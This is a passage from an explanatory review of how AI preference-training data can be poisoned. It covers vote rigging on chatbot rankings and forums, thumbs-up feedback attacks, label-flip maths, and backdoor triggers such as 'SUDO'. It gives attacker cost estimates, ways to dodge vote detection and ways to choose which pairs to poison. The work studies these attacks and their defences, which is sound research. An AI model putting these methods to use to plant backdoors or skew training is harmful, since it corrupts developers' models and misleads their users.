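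Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers on defences and estimated an attacker's costs with a simple formula:

total cost = (number of accounts × price of an account) + (number of actions × cost per action) + cost of the classifier

An action is a prompt or a vote. Without defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the attacker pays only for the classifier, about $440. Requiring a login and limiting each account's activity raises the amount the attacker must spend on accounts. With a limit of 100 prompts per account, the 206,000 prompts in the earlier simulation would take 2,060 accounts. The total cost then depends heavily on the price of an account, which is higher if the site requires a phone number, because phone numbers are harder to get in bulk than email addresses.

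The site could also reject prompts that someone has used before. Huang and colleagues estimated that this would cost the attacker about $2.20 per prompt, because each new prompt would need its own classifier. The same 206,000 prompts would then cost about $450,000. That is probably too high, because Min and colleagues trained a single classifier to recognise 25 models, and it still worked on prompts it hadn't seen. On real responses from the site, it correctly identified between 22 and 30 of every 30, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

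Detecting dishonest voters has had mixed results. Min and colleagues removed 80% of one attack's gain by suspending accounts that kept giving the same vote, but an attacker can avoid suspension by varying the votes. Comparing each account with normal voting patterns caught several attacks, but when the attacker cast about 20% of the votes honestly, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. Min and colleagues also tried discarding any vote against a model expected to win at least 70% of the time. The attack still gained six or seven places instead of nine or ten, and the rule also discards honest votes for the less favored model.

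Forums could use many of the same defences, and some already do. Stack Exchange, for instance, has traditionally let accounts vote only after they earn some reputation. But a forum attacker can see the planted answer, so they don't need a classifier and don't have to wait for a random pair to appear.

### Thumbs up inside a chatbot

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and their makers may train on the votes. As with written reactions in chat logs, users choose the label but not the answer, which the model writes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a way around this limit using only prompts and votes.

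The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply that a wag is an animal from the African jungle if it lands on heads, or that a wag is not a recognised species if it lands on tails. The attacker then upvotes the false reply and downvotes the true one. The coin makes both replies reasonably likely, so the false one appears often enough to be upvoted, but not so often that training can hardly make it more likely. GPT-5 gave the false reply 43% of the time, and two small open models gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

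The researchers trained mainly with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which learns from single responses marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs:

loss = 1 − sigmoid(f × β × (r − z))

Here f is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, r is the log ratio of the response's new probability to its starting probability, as in DPO, and z measures how much the model has changed overall. Training lowers the loss by making upvoted responses more likely and downvoted ones less likely.

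They trained Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 200 poisoned examples and 1,800 from an ordinary preference dataset. They then had the model choose between a true and a false statement about wags, without mentioning a coin. It chose the false one 51% of the time, up from 5% before the attack. The figure rose to 65% if the attacker had ended each coin-flip prompt with the question "What is a wag?" In the same kind of test on financial news, the rate of false choices rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check would probably not have revealed the attack.

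The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, as with the planted documents in pretraining. The false news had a statistically significant effect with 100 poisoned examples. The model still chose it 73% of the time when the researchers added 10,000 ordinary examples. A single persistent user could plausibly cast 100 or 200 votes.

The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers, which is how people normally use a chatbot. With up to 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned, the model still answered questions about wags and the financial news as before. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, planted content appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was the exception, because after only 200 poisoned examples the model left out a basic security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to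 make a model favour something it already does than to teach it a new fact. Getting a model to recommend a well-known blender is probably closer to favouring something it already does.

The effect also depended on the training method. With DPO, the planted answers increased by only 11% in the multiple-choice test and appeared in 5% of open-ended answers. This looks considerably weaker than the effect with KTO, though the researchers describe the two as comparable. They assembled the feedback themselves to imitate a user's logs and did not test a commercial product. The maker of such a product might filter out odd prompts or combine the votes with far more than 10,000 others.

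Unlike a developer who copies a forum, a chatbot's maker knows which account cast each vote, can limit how much any one user contributes, and can search for prompts that tell the model what to say. But other users don't see a chatbot's false reply, so they can't vote against it as a forum's readers could. Feedback given to one company's chatbot mainly affects that company's models, while an answer on a public forum can reach every developer who copies it.

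### Winning real votes

If the blender company writes good answers and honest readers upvote them, as in the original example, the forum has no false votes to find. Stack Exchange requires people to disclose a connection to a product they recommend, but a company that ignores the rule may be hard to catch if its answers are useful.

The blender company can improve its chances by concentrating on questions where its product does help, or where the only existing answer is poor. Fleisig and colleagues tested a similar attack on chatbot rankings, in which every vote was honest but the attacker chose prompts that suited one model. By adding Hungarian prompts, they moved a model called Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. Some models changed rank with as few as 500 extra prompts.

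However, honest votes probably do less than rigged ones to raise the reward for the brand name, which is a drawback for the attacker. If a planted answer wins because it is clearer than its rival, training can raise the reward for clarity and not for the brand name. Suppose the company's answers are exactly as good as their rivals and readers don't care about the brand. The company's answers will win half their comparisons, and the best-fitting bonus for the brand name is zero. If fake votes raise the win rate to 75%, the best-fitting bonus is log(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1 points, because nothing else explains the extra wins.

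An attack that relies on honest votes may work better when the reward model can't detect what readers liked. For example, a company might post answers with soup recipes that reliably work and consistently name its blender. People who try a recipe find out whether the soup is smooth, but the reward model may not be able to tell from the text. The blender's name then becomes a useful clue to which answer won, and the model may learn to reward it.

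## Why can a small share of planted comparisons move a reward?

A forum dataset covers topics from soup to divorce law, and most of its pairs have no bearing on whether a reward model favours a particular blender. The blender company therefore only has to plant more comparisons than there are honest ones involving its brand, and there may be very few of those.

### The comparisons that involve the brand

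Suppose a reward model scores each answer on its general quality and adds a bonus, b, if the answer names the brand. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so b has no effect when both answers name the brand or neither does. The model therefore learns b only from pairs in which exactly one answer names the brand.

Take a dataset of 349,000 pairs, about the size of the one that *Best-of-Venom* poisoned. The other numbers here are invented. In 100 of the pairs, one answer names the brand and an equally good one doesn't, and the brand wins 50 times. The best-fitting bonus is then zero. Now the company adds 300 pairs that its brand wins:

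win rate = (50 + 300) / (100 + 300) = 87.5%

bonus = log(350 / 50) = log 7 ≈ 1.95

The company's planted pairs make up 0.09% of the dataset, but its local share, meaning its share of the pairs that determine the bonus, is 75%.

The example relies on a general property of the Bradley-Terry loss. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that minimising this loss brings the predicted win rates as close as possible to the observed ones, with more weight on comparisons that occur more often. If some set of scores can reproduce the observed rates exactly, training with enough data will find it. This holds whether the comparisons are honest or planted.

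If the brand wins half of n honest comparisons and the company adds k planted wins, the bonus is:

bonus = log(1 + 2k / n)

With 1,000 honest comparisons instead of 100, the same 300 planted wins would give a bonus of only 0.47, and with 10,000 they would give 0.06. A little-known brand is therefore much easier to promote than a famous one. Similarly, Fleisig and colleagues found that chatbots near the top of a ranking were harder to move, partly because they had already been in more comparisons.

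Planting more wins also has diminishing returns. Doubling them from 300 to 600 raises the bonus only from 1.95 to 2.56. If the trigger phrase is made up, it has no honest comparisons, so the formula gives no finite answer. The bonus then keeps growing until training stops or a penalty on large scores limits it.

An attacker who can reverse existing labels needs far fewer pairs, because each reversal removes a loss and adds a win. Reversing 38 of the brand's 50 losses would leave 88 wins and 12 losses, giving a bonus of 1.99. On a forum, a few extra votes in the right threads might reverse these labels.

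An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the change. If 100 of 349,000 honest pairs involve the brand, a test set of 5,000 would contain one or two of them. Even if the model got both wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 0.04 percentage points.

Random label errors are much less efficient than planted ones. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped randomly chosen labels in a well-known preference dataset and measured the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. Halving that gap took swaps in 16% of pairs for one reward model and 33% for a larger one. Random swaps pull every win rate toward 50%, which weakens what the model has learned but doesn't create a bonus for a brand. The attack in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) instead finds the pairs on a topic the attacker chooses and reverses labels only in those pairs.

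A real reward model has no separate bonus for every brand and must learn which features predict the chosen response. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model that learned surface cues because they predicted the chosen responses in its training data. A brand name could become such a cue, but the model might instead reward another feature the planted answers share, such as their cheerful tone. It might also learn a bonus for naming any product. Honest comparisons involving other products would then count against the company as well, and the company's local share would shrink.

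### From a bonus to a changed policy

Reinforcement learning can turn a modest bonus into a large change in behaviour. In theory, a policy that maximises reward under a drift penalty has a simple form, which *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* uses to define the attacker's target:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

If two kinds of answer differ only in reward, training multiplies the odds of the favoured kind by exp(gap / β), where the gap is the difference in reward. With a gap of log 7 and β = 0.5, that factor is 7² = 49. A policy that named the brand in 1% of its soup answers before training starts with odds of 1 to 99. Training raises the odds to 49 to 99, so the policy then names the brand in about 33% of its soup answers.

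The table shows how much this depends on β.

| β | Factor applied to the odds | Starting from 1% | Starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 7 | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 49 | 33% | 4.7% |
| 0.1 | about 280 million | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The last row is misleading as a forecast because it describes the policy that training would eventually reach with unlimited samples. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy produces. If the policy mentions the brand in 0.1% of answers and generates eight answers per prompt, only 0.8% of prompts will have at least one answer that mentions it. The bonus has no direct effect on training for the other 99.2%.

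Best-of-N makes this limit easy to calculate. If the reward always prefers an answer that names the brand, the brand wins whenever it appears at least once among the N samples:

chance that the brand wins = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p is the chance that a single sample names the brand. With N = 32, the largest number that Fan and colleagues used, the brand wins about 82% of the time if p is 5.3%, 28% if p is 1%, and 3% if p is 0.1%. If p is zero, the brand never wins, however large the bonus.

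These figures assume that an answer with the brand always outscores one without it, whatever their quality. A bonus of 1.95 is too small to guarantee that. If the scores otherwise follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, a single answer with the bonus would beat all 31 others without it a little under half the time.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a more general rule for how training changes any trait of a model's responses. They found that it matches the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait in a population. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the equation reduces to:

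change in frequency = p(1 − p) × (average growth with the trait − average growth without it)

A response's growth is its new probability divided by its old one. If growth in one training step is 0.1 higher for responses with a trait than for the others, a trait with a frequency of 50% gains 2.5 percentage points, and one with a frequency of 1% gains about 0.1 percentage points. The frequency of a trait that no response displays can't change, which Soubki and colleagues confirmed in a small simulation.

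Their equation doesn't require the reward to measure the trait directly. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a user's hint in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Following hints had often coincided with answering correctly, so rewarding correct answers also reinforced following hints. The blender company might benefit in the same way if the policy's best soup answers already tend to name its product.

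A planted bonus would usually explain only a small part of the variation in reward, since most answers differ in many other ways, but it may still be enough to influence the policy. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy picked up a trait through a judge model's scores. The experimenters scored every response with two judges and split the reward into a part the judges shared and a part on which they differed. The second part accounted for only a few percent of the reward's variance, but removing it stopped the transfer in both settings they tested. A weak but consistent preference can add up over many training steps, whereas random variation tends to cancel out.

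### Planted pages instead of planted votes

The local share works differently when a reward model learns from raw text. In Fan and colleagues' method, a planted continuation doesn't need votes, but it loses as many comparisons as it wins, so its effect should depend on the subject.

Pukdee and colleagues offer a way to work out what a reward model would learn from this. If a dataset's chosen and rejected responses are independent of each other for any given prompt, the best-fitting score is log(how often a response is chosen / how often it is rejected). The rejected continuations in Fan and colleagues' method come from other passages, so the score for naming the brand would be roughly:

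score = log(share of continuations naming the brand after this kind of passage / share naming it after any passage)

Fan and colleagues' mathematical text made about 7,000 items. Imagine a general collection of the same size with 100 items about soup. The brand appears in 1% of continuations on every subject, so its score is always log 1 = 0. The company then plants 70 soup items that name the brand, equal to 1% of the collection. The brand now appears in 71 of 170 soup continuations (42%) but in only 2% of continuations overall. Its score rises to about 3.0 after a soup passage and falls to about −0.7 after a passage on any other subject, where the brand is now more common among the rejected continuations than among the chosen ones.

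An attacker who wants the same behaviour on every subject would gain little by repeating a slogan across the web, because a phrase scores zero if it follows every kind of passage equally often.

Two details of the method make the attack harder than this calculation suggests. First, an item of 1,536 tokens is about 1,150 words, so the company would have to write around 80,000 words to fill 70 items. A short comment on somebody else's page would fill only a small part of an item. Second, neighbouring pieces of the same page often end up in one batch. If the company publishes a single long guide to soup, many of the rejected continuations will also praise the blender, so the brand name will no longer help identify the right one. Many separate pages would probably work better.

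Apparently, nobody has tested any of this by planting text in a continuation-based reward.

### Choosing which labels to flip

So far the company has treated all comparisons on its subject alike. An attacker who can see the dataset could choose the comparisons most useful to the attack, and several groups have worked out mathematically how effective such an attack could be.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied DPO with a simplified policy, in which each response has a fixed list of features and training learns only a weight for each feature. They proved that flipping a label always changes the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the weights, by the same amount:

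change in gradient = ± β × (features of one response − features of the other)

The change from each flip doesn't depend on the weights, so an attacker can calculate it before training starts. The attacker then has to find the smallest set of flips whose changes, added as vectors, produce the push they need. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, but quick approximations can work well. In a test on 50 pairs from SHP, the researchers built an attack from seven flips, and both of their search methods recovered exactly those seven.

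The test used a small model and 14% of the labels, so it is weak evidence of how many flips a large reward model would withstand. Yang and colleagues also proved limits on what K flips can achieve. Their combined effect grows only with the square root of K if the changes they cause point in unrelated directions, but with K itself if the changes all point the same way. A hundred flips that point the same way could therefore have ten times the effect of a hundred unrelated ones. Comparisons that all reward the same brand name cause changes that point in nearly the same direction.

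A follow-up by the same researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, removes the pairs whose flips could have the greatest effect, and then limits how far an attacker can move the trained weights:

movement ≤ (largest possible error in the gradient) / (least resistance from the remaining data)

A reward's resistance to planted comparisons depends on how much the compared responses differ in each feature, and it is low for a feature that few comparisons involve. After filtering, the error in the reward includes both the effect of the flipped comparisons that remain and the distortion from removing good ones.

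This is another way to describe the local share. Adding a million honest comparisons about divorce law leaves the bonus unchanged, because it reduces the planted pairs' part of the average gradient and the average resistance on the brand name by the same factor.

An attacker may also be able to produce the same reward with fewer label flips. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* shows that different sets of flips can produce exactly the same reward, and gives a method for finding the smallest set. The method removes the most flips when the reward model has few features compared with the number of pairs. That is likely with web data, since a scoring layer may use a few thousand features while a forum supplies millions of comparisons. The proof assumes that the features stay fixed and that the attacker can adjust the probability of each label, not just reverse it,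 so the reduction could be smaller in practice.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many added pairs are enough to impose a complete target policy, and the number grows in proportion to the clean dataset. This is compatible with the idea of a local share, because the attacker in the paper wants to dictate the answer to every prompt, so every honest comparison may count against the attack. For the blender company, only comparisons that involve its brand count against the attack. If a larger copy of the forum contains twice as many of those, the company also needs twice as many planted wins.

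The figure is also an upper limit on the number of pairs needed, so a clever attacker might need fewer. Nika and colleagues also proved a lower limit for DPO, but it becomes uninformative when the clean dataset is large. Their comparison of methods suggests that the further the target is from the starting policy, the harder DPO is to poison relative to reinforcement learning.

### Rewards that resist poisoning

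Some rewards can't be poisoned with a small amount of tampering. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for this in a simplified form of reinforcement learning, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The attacker watches training and can alter each reward, and the tampering is measured by the size of each change.

The test is whether some other set of weights would leave the reward for the attacker's preferred behaviour unchanged but make every alternative worse. If such weights exist, the attacker can leave the reward alone whenever the policy behaves as desired and lower it otherwise. Because the policy soon stops trying the alternatives, the total amount of tampering grows more slowly than the length of training. If no such weights exist, it grows in proportion to the length of training, even if the developer's algorithm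 has no special defences.

Suppose a reward depends only on clarity, and the company's answer has a clarity of 1 while a rival answer has a clarity of 2. If the reward for the company's answer stays the same, the weight on clarity must too, so the rival still scores twice as much and an attack with few planted comparisons fails. Now add a second feature for naming the brand, which only the company's answer does. The attacker can move all the weight from clarity to the brand, which keeps the company's score at 1 and lowers the rival's to 0.

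The researchers also tried the test on standard reinforcement learning tasks, which fit the simplified form only approximately, and it distinguished tasks that were easy to poison from those that were hard. They did not test language models. A reward model built on a language model can almost certainly distinguish brand names, so it probably has the extra feature that the attack needs. A reward that checks only whether a number is correct lacks that feature, although an attacker could still try to change the number it checks against.

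## How much poisoned preference data changes a trained model in experiments?

The formulas suggest that a few hundred planted comparisons can give a little-known brand a sizeable bonus. Experiments on real models only partly support this. In some, poisoning 1% of the preference data made a policy mention a brand in nearly every answer, while in others poisoning 10% had little effect. The experiments differed in what the attacker controlled, what behaviour the attacker wanted and how the model was trained, so the percentages mean little without those details.

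### Brand names planted in Reddit data

*Best-of-Venom* poisoned SHP, the dataset built from Reddit votes. The researchers picked six targets (Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Shell, Planned Parenthood, Antifa and refugees) and tried to make a policy mention each one, either favourably or unfavourably. They had PaLM 2, a Google language model, write replies that resembled popular ones in the dataset but mentioned the target in the intended tone.

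They then added three kinds of preference pair:

- In 2,000 pairs, the planted reply beat a reply that had lost its original comparison.
- In 750 pairs, the planted reply beat a reply that mentioned the same name in the opposite tone.
- In 750 pairs, a reply that had lost its original comparison beat the one with the opposite tone.

If the blender company did this, the first kind of pair would teach the reward model to rate praise for its blender above an ordinary poor answer. The other two kinds would teach it to rate criticism of the blender below both. The 3,500 pairs made up 1% of the dataset.

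The poison did not affect the reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons, which was 72.6% without it and 72.7% with it. But when the researchers compared planted replies with the original winners, a pairing that never appeared in training, the poisoned reward models scored the planted reply higher 90% of the time, compared with 65% for an unpoisoned model. The unpoisoned rate may be that high because PaLM 2 writes better than most Reddit users. The change was larger on a second dataset, made of chatbot responses, where 4.6% poison raised the rate from 22% to 88%.

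The researchers then trained a policy with 11 billion parameters through three rounds of Best-of-N. In each round, they sampled 32 responses per prompt and fine-tuned the policy on the top responses. They counted an attack as successful if the name appeared in the intended tone in a growing share of the top responses, and in at least 10% of them after the third round. They tested 24 attacks, one for each combination of six names, two tones and two datasets, and 18 succeeded.

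Favourable mentions were much easier to plant than unfavourable ones. Ten of the 12 attacks that promoted a name made the policy mention it favourably in at least 95% of its answers to the test prompts. Five of the 12 attacks that disparaged a name produced unfavourable mentions in 3% of answers or fewer. On the Reddit data, for instance, unfavourable mentions of Coca-Cola appeared in at most 2.8% of answers. With this method, the blender company would probably find it easier to promote its own product than to discredit a rival's.

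A rate of 95% might be higher than the company wants. The planted pairs came from randomly chosen prompts, and the policy learned to mention the name even where it was irrelevant. People would soon notice a chatbot that recommends a blender to someone asking about divorce law. Planting pairs only in threads about soup might avoid this, but the researchers left more targeted attacks to later work.

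The 1% figure also leaves out the fine-tuning before the Best-of-N rounds, when the researchers trained the policy on winning replies, including the 2,000 planted ones. SHP has only about 39,000 training prompts, and the researchers kept one original reply for each, so the planted replies made up 5.1% of the fine-tuning data. The policy had therefore learned to mention the name before the poisoned reward influenced it.

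The researchers found two thresholds that separated success from failure:

- The fine-tuned policy had to mention the name in the right tone in more than 5.3% of its samples.
- The reward model had to score the planted reply above the original winner at least 82.8% of the time. One attack succeeded with only 71.4%, but barely, reaching 11.2% of answers.

They conclude that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need to choose a name that the policy already mentions in more than 5.3% of its answers. Very few brands appear that often across all subjects, though some might within their own field. The thresholds come from 24 attacks on one pair of models from the older Flan-T5 family, so the exact numbers may not hold for current models.

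A developer who fine-tunes a model on a forum's top answers and trains a reward model on its votes might unknowingly poison both stages. To match the experiment, however, the blender company would need to plant one reply for every 20 threads in the dataset. It could do that if the dataset contained only threads about soup, but not if it covered all of Reddit.

### Getting a backdoor through reinforcement learning

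Rando and Tramèr needed more poisoned data than this, even though their attack used a trigger word. They used a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 pairs in which annotators had chosen the less harmful response. In the poisoned pairs, they added the trigger "SUDO" to the prompt and swapped the labels to mark the more harmful response as preferred.

With 0.5% of the training pairs (212) poisoned, the reward model scored the safe response higher 44% of the time on prompts with the trigger, down from 75%. Both figures are averages over models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On prompts without the trigger, accuracy hardly changed, even with 10% of the pairs poisoned.

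The backdoor carried over to the policy only when about 5% of the pairs, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. The policy was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. There are several likely reasons why this took ten times as much poisoned data.

With 0.5% of the preference data poisoned, the reward model preferred the harmful response in only 56% of the triggered pairs, which is close to chance. With 5% poisoned, the figure was about 72%, and the gaps between the scores were larger, so the policy had more to gain from a harmful response.

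The policy also has to produce harmful responses during reinforcement learning before that reward can reinforce them. Rando and Tramèr used the same prompts to train the reward model and the policy, so with 0.5% of them poisoned, only one prompt in 200 contained the trigger at this stage. Poisoning more prompts gave the policy more opportunities to produce such responses. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that this kind of training may resist a few deliberately false labels because it has to cope with a lot of honest disagreement between annotators.

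The 5% figure depended on how long the model trained and which prompts were poisoned. When the researchers ran reinforcement learning for two passes over the data instead of one, 3% was enough, although the backdoor was weaker. It was also enough when they poisoned only prompts about murder, but that backdoor rarely worked on other harmful subjects. The blender company also cares about one subject, so the murder-only result is probably more relevant to it.

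Rando and Tramèr take the two-pass result to mean that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the policy is trained on. Researchers who planted backdoors in pretraining data found the opposite. The two-pass result doesn't settle the question, because training on the same prompt twice isn't the same as training on two different prompts.

Later experiments gave conflicting results on how much poisoned data reinforcement learning can withstand. For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr had also fine-tuned their policies on winning responses from the poisoned dataset. They say the attack works without this step. But *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* tested newer models and found that the attack almost always failed when 5% of the reward model's pairs were poisoned and the fine-tuning data was clean. It also failed when only the fine-tuning data was poisoned,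 because PPO with a clean reward then suppressed the backdoor.

When both the fine-tuning data and the reward were poisoned, the backdoor worked in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but not in one with 1.7 billion. Poisoned fine-tuning seems to teach the policy the behaviour, and the poisoned reward then seems to keep reinforcement learning from suppressing it. The 5.3% threshold in *Best-of-Venom* also supports this explanation.

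In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) got a backdoor to survive PPO with only 1% of the pairs poisoned. When a violent request contained "SUDO", models with 2 and 3 billion parameters gave harmful responses about 62% of the time, compared with 23 to 24% for normal prompts. The attack was narrow, since they poisoned only violent requests. The conditions also favoured it, because they put poisoned data into fine-tuning too and chose the training settings using tests of the "SUDO" attack. Reinforcement learning can therefore be backdoored with less than 5% of the data poisoned, but an attacker who can't influence fine-tuning may need more than 1%.

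### When the attacker controls only the text

Both of those attacks swap labels, which a person posting on the web can't do directly. Tong and colleagues tested how much this matters, using a judge model instead of a reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to grade responses from 1 to 5 and planted a trigger in its training data. They measured the average grade for responses containing the trigger before and after the poisoning.

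| What the attacker controls | Rare word as trigger | Writing style as trigger | Sentence structure as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (web poisoning) | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Text and labels (dishonest annotator) | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
| Text, labels and choice of items | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

The paper describes the web result, a one-point rise in the grade, as a 20% increase because the maximum grade is five points. The grade rose only when the trigger was the rare word "cf", and it fell slightly with the other two triggers. Even with "cf", only one of the 80 test responses (about 1%) received the top grade, compared with about 94% when the attacker controlled everything.

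The web attack was probably weaker because the researchers could not change grades, so they had to add the trigger to responses that already had the top grade. The judge could learn to give those responses a high grade for their quality and ignore the trigger. In the strongest attack, they used only responses with lower grades and changed the grades to 5, so only the trigger could explain the high grade. An attacker who relies on honest forum votes faces the same problem as in the web attack.

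The web attack may also have used less poisoned data. Tong and colleagues set the share at 10%, but their description suggests that for this attack they changed only the top-graded responses within a random sample, and about a fifth of all responses had the top grade. If so, the comparison overstates how much an attacker gains by controlling labels.

In a second test, where the judge chose between two responses, the effect did not grow steadily with the attacker's control. Controlling the text raised the attacker's win rate from 19% to 31%, controlling the labels as well lowered it from 27.5% to 25%, and full control raised it from 22.5% to 95%. Each test used only 80 prompts, so small differences may be due to chance.

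The fact that the rare word worked at all is encouraging for the blender company, because an unusual brand name is more like a rare word than a writing style. But the attackers in this study also owned the model being evaluated and had trained it to put "cf" in every response. The blender company doesn't own the developer's policy, so it would have to rely on the policy mentioning the blender on its own.

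### Poisoning DPO

DPO removes one obstacle for the attacker because it trains the policy directly on the responses in the dataset. The policy therefore learns from the attacker's text even if it would never have generated anything similar.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (*PoisonBench*, 2024) tested preference-data poisoning on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They poisoned 3% of Anthropic's comparisons and left the fine-tuning data clean. In each poisoned pair, they had another model rewrite the winning response to include a name or subject, and added the sentence "What do you think?" to the prompt as a trigger. They then measured how much more often the poisoned policy mentioned that name or subject after the trigger than an unpoisoned policy did.

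The results varied greatly between models, and even between names in the same model. The table shows some of the increases, in percentage points.

| Model | Tesla | Starbucks | Trump | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5 9B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.8 | 77.7 | 1.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.6 | 14.3 | 86.1 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66.5 | 54.4 | 76.8 | 18.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 64.8 | 97.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |

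Averaged over the four names, the increase ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5 9B to 82 for Qwen1.5 14B. Larger models were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the average was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the largest. Fu and colleagues suggest that differences in pretraining data, design and training methods may be responsible, but they didn't isolate a cause. So an attacker who doesn't know which model a developer will use can't predict the result.

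The attacker in this experiment leaves the preference labels unchanged and adds the brand name to the winning response. A forum user could do much the same by adding the name to an answer after it has collected its votes. Getting the trigger into the prompt is harder, because on a forum the prompt is somebody else's question. The blender company could ask its own questions or look for ones that already end in "What do you think?" A subject such as soup might also serve as a trigger, without any special phrase.

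### The backdoor with 0.5% poison

In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) report the lowest poison share in these DPO experiments. They repeated Rando and Tramèr's type of attack, with a trigger in the prompt and swapped labels, on three models with about 7 billion parameters. They needed to poison 4 to 5% of the data when they picked pairs at random, but achieved a similar effect with 0.5%, or about 212 pairs, when they chose them carefully.

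Their method depends on how DPO weights each pair. The further the chosen response is already ahead of the rejected one, the less the pair changes the model:

weight of a pair = sigmoid(−lead)

The lead is the chosen response's DPO reward minus the rejected response's. If the lead is 3, the pair's weight in the gradient is about 5%. Swapping the labels changes the lead to −3 and raises the weight to about 95%. The most useful pairs for an attacker to swap are therefore the ones a cleanly trained model gets right by the widest margin.

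GPT-4 rated Llama 2's harmfulness at 3.4 on a five-point scale after five passes over data in which 0.5% of the preference pairs had been carefully chosen and poisoned. When the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, the score was 2.3 at 0.5% and 3.4 at 4%. After only two passes, choosing the pairs carefully made almost no difference at 0.5%. The attack was also weaker in Mistral, where its effect nearly tripled when the poisoned share rose from 0.5% to 1%.

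An outsider could hardly use this method, because it requires training a model on the developer's clean data and then measuring that model's lead on every pair. The best pairs to poison also depend on the model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either, so an attacker who practised on a different model from the developer's would choose mostly the wrong pairs.

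Pathmanathan and colleagues found attacks without a trigger much harder. Even with carefully chosen pairs, they had to swap the labels of 25% of the dataset to match the effect of swapping 50% at random. *Best-of-Venom* used only 1% poisoned data and no trigger, but its attack had much less honest data to counteract it. Very few Reddit comparisons mention Coca-Cola, whereas every honest pair in a harmlessness dataset trains the model to avoid harm.

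### A preference that the policy learns but rarely acts on

In October 2026, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reported much weaker results with DPO. In each poisoned pair, the chosen response expressed a negative view of AI, and the rejected one gave similar information without that view. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the attack's success rate on new prompts about AI rose from 1% to 30% for Pythia 2.8B and from 1% to 7% for Qwen2.5 7B.

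The models had learned the planted pairs very well, but this rarely affected the text they generated. Before DPO, Pythia gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in 6.5% of the poisoned training pairs. After DPO, it did so in 98.7%. Qwen's figure rose from 1.3% to 99.6%.

A possible explanation, which the paper also offers, is that DPO only compares two responses. If a policy gives the planted response a probability of one in a million and the ordinary one a probability of one in 10,000, training can reverse their order by reducing the ordinary response to one in 100 million. The planted response is then the more likely of the two but remains as rare as before. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, directly raises the probability of the planted text. In the paper's main experiments, it produced success rates of 82 to 100% with 2 to 10% of the data poisoned.

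These results contradict Fu and colleagues less sharply than they seem to. The Tesla and Trump attacks in the earlier study also had little effect on Qwen2.5 7B, the model with 7% success here. Inserting one word is probably easier to learn than expressing a negative opinion in many different ways. The newer experiment also covers only two models, with one training run each. Still, it shows that Pathmanathan and colleagues' 0.5% can't serve as a general estimate for DPO.

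### Adding a little poison to fine-tuning

The same preference data can do more damage if the attacker has reached the fine-tuning stage first. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* tested this with DPO as well as PPO, using the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games" as the trigger. The attack succeeded when the policy complied with a harmful request that contained the phrase. For Qwen3 1.7B, the results were:

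| Poisoned share of refusal examples in fine-tuning | Poisoned share of preference pairs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |

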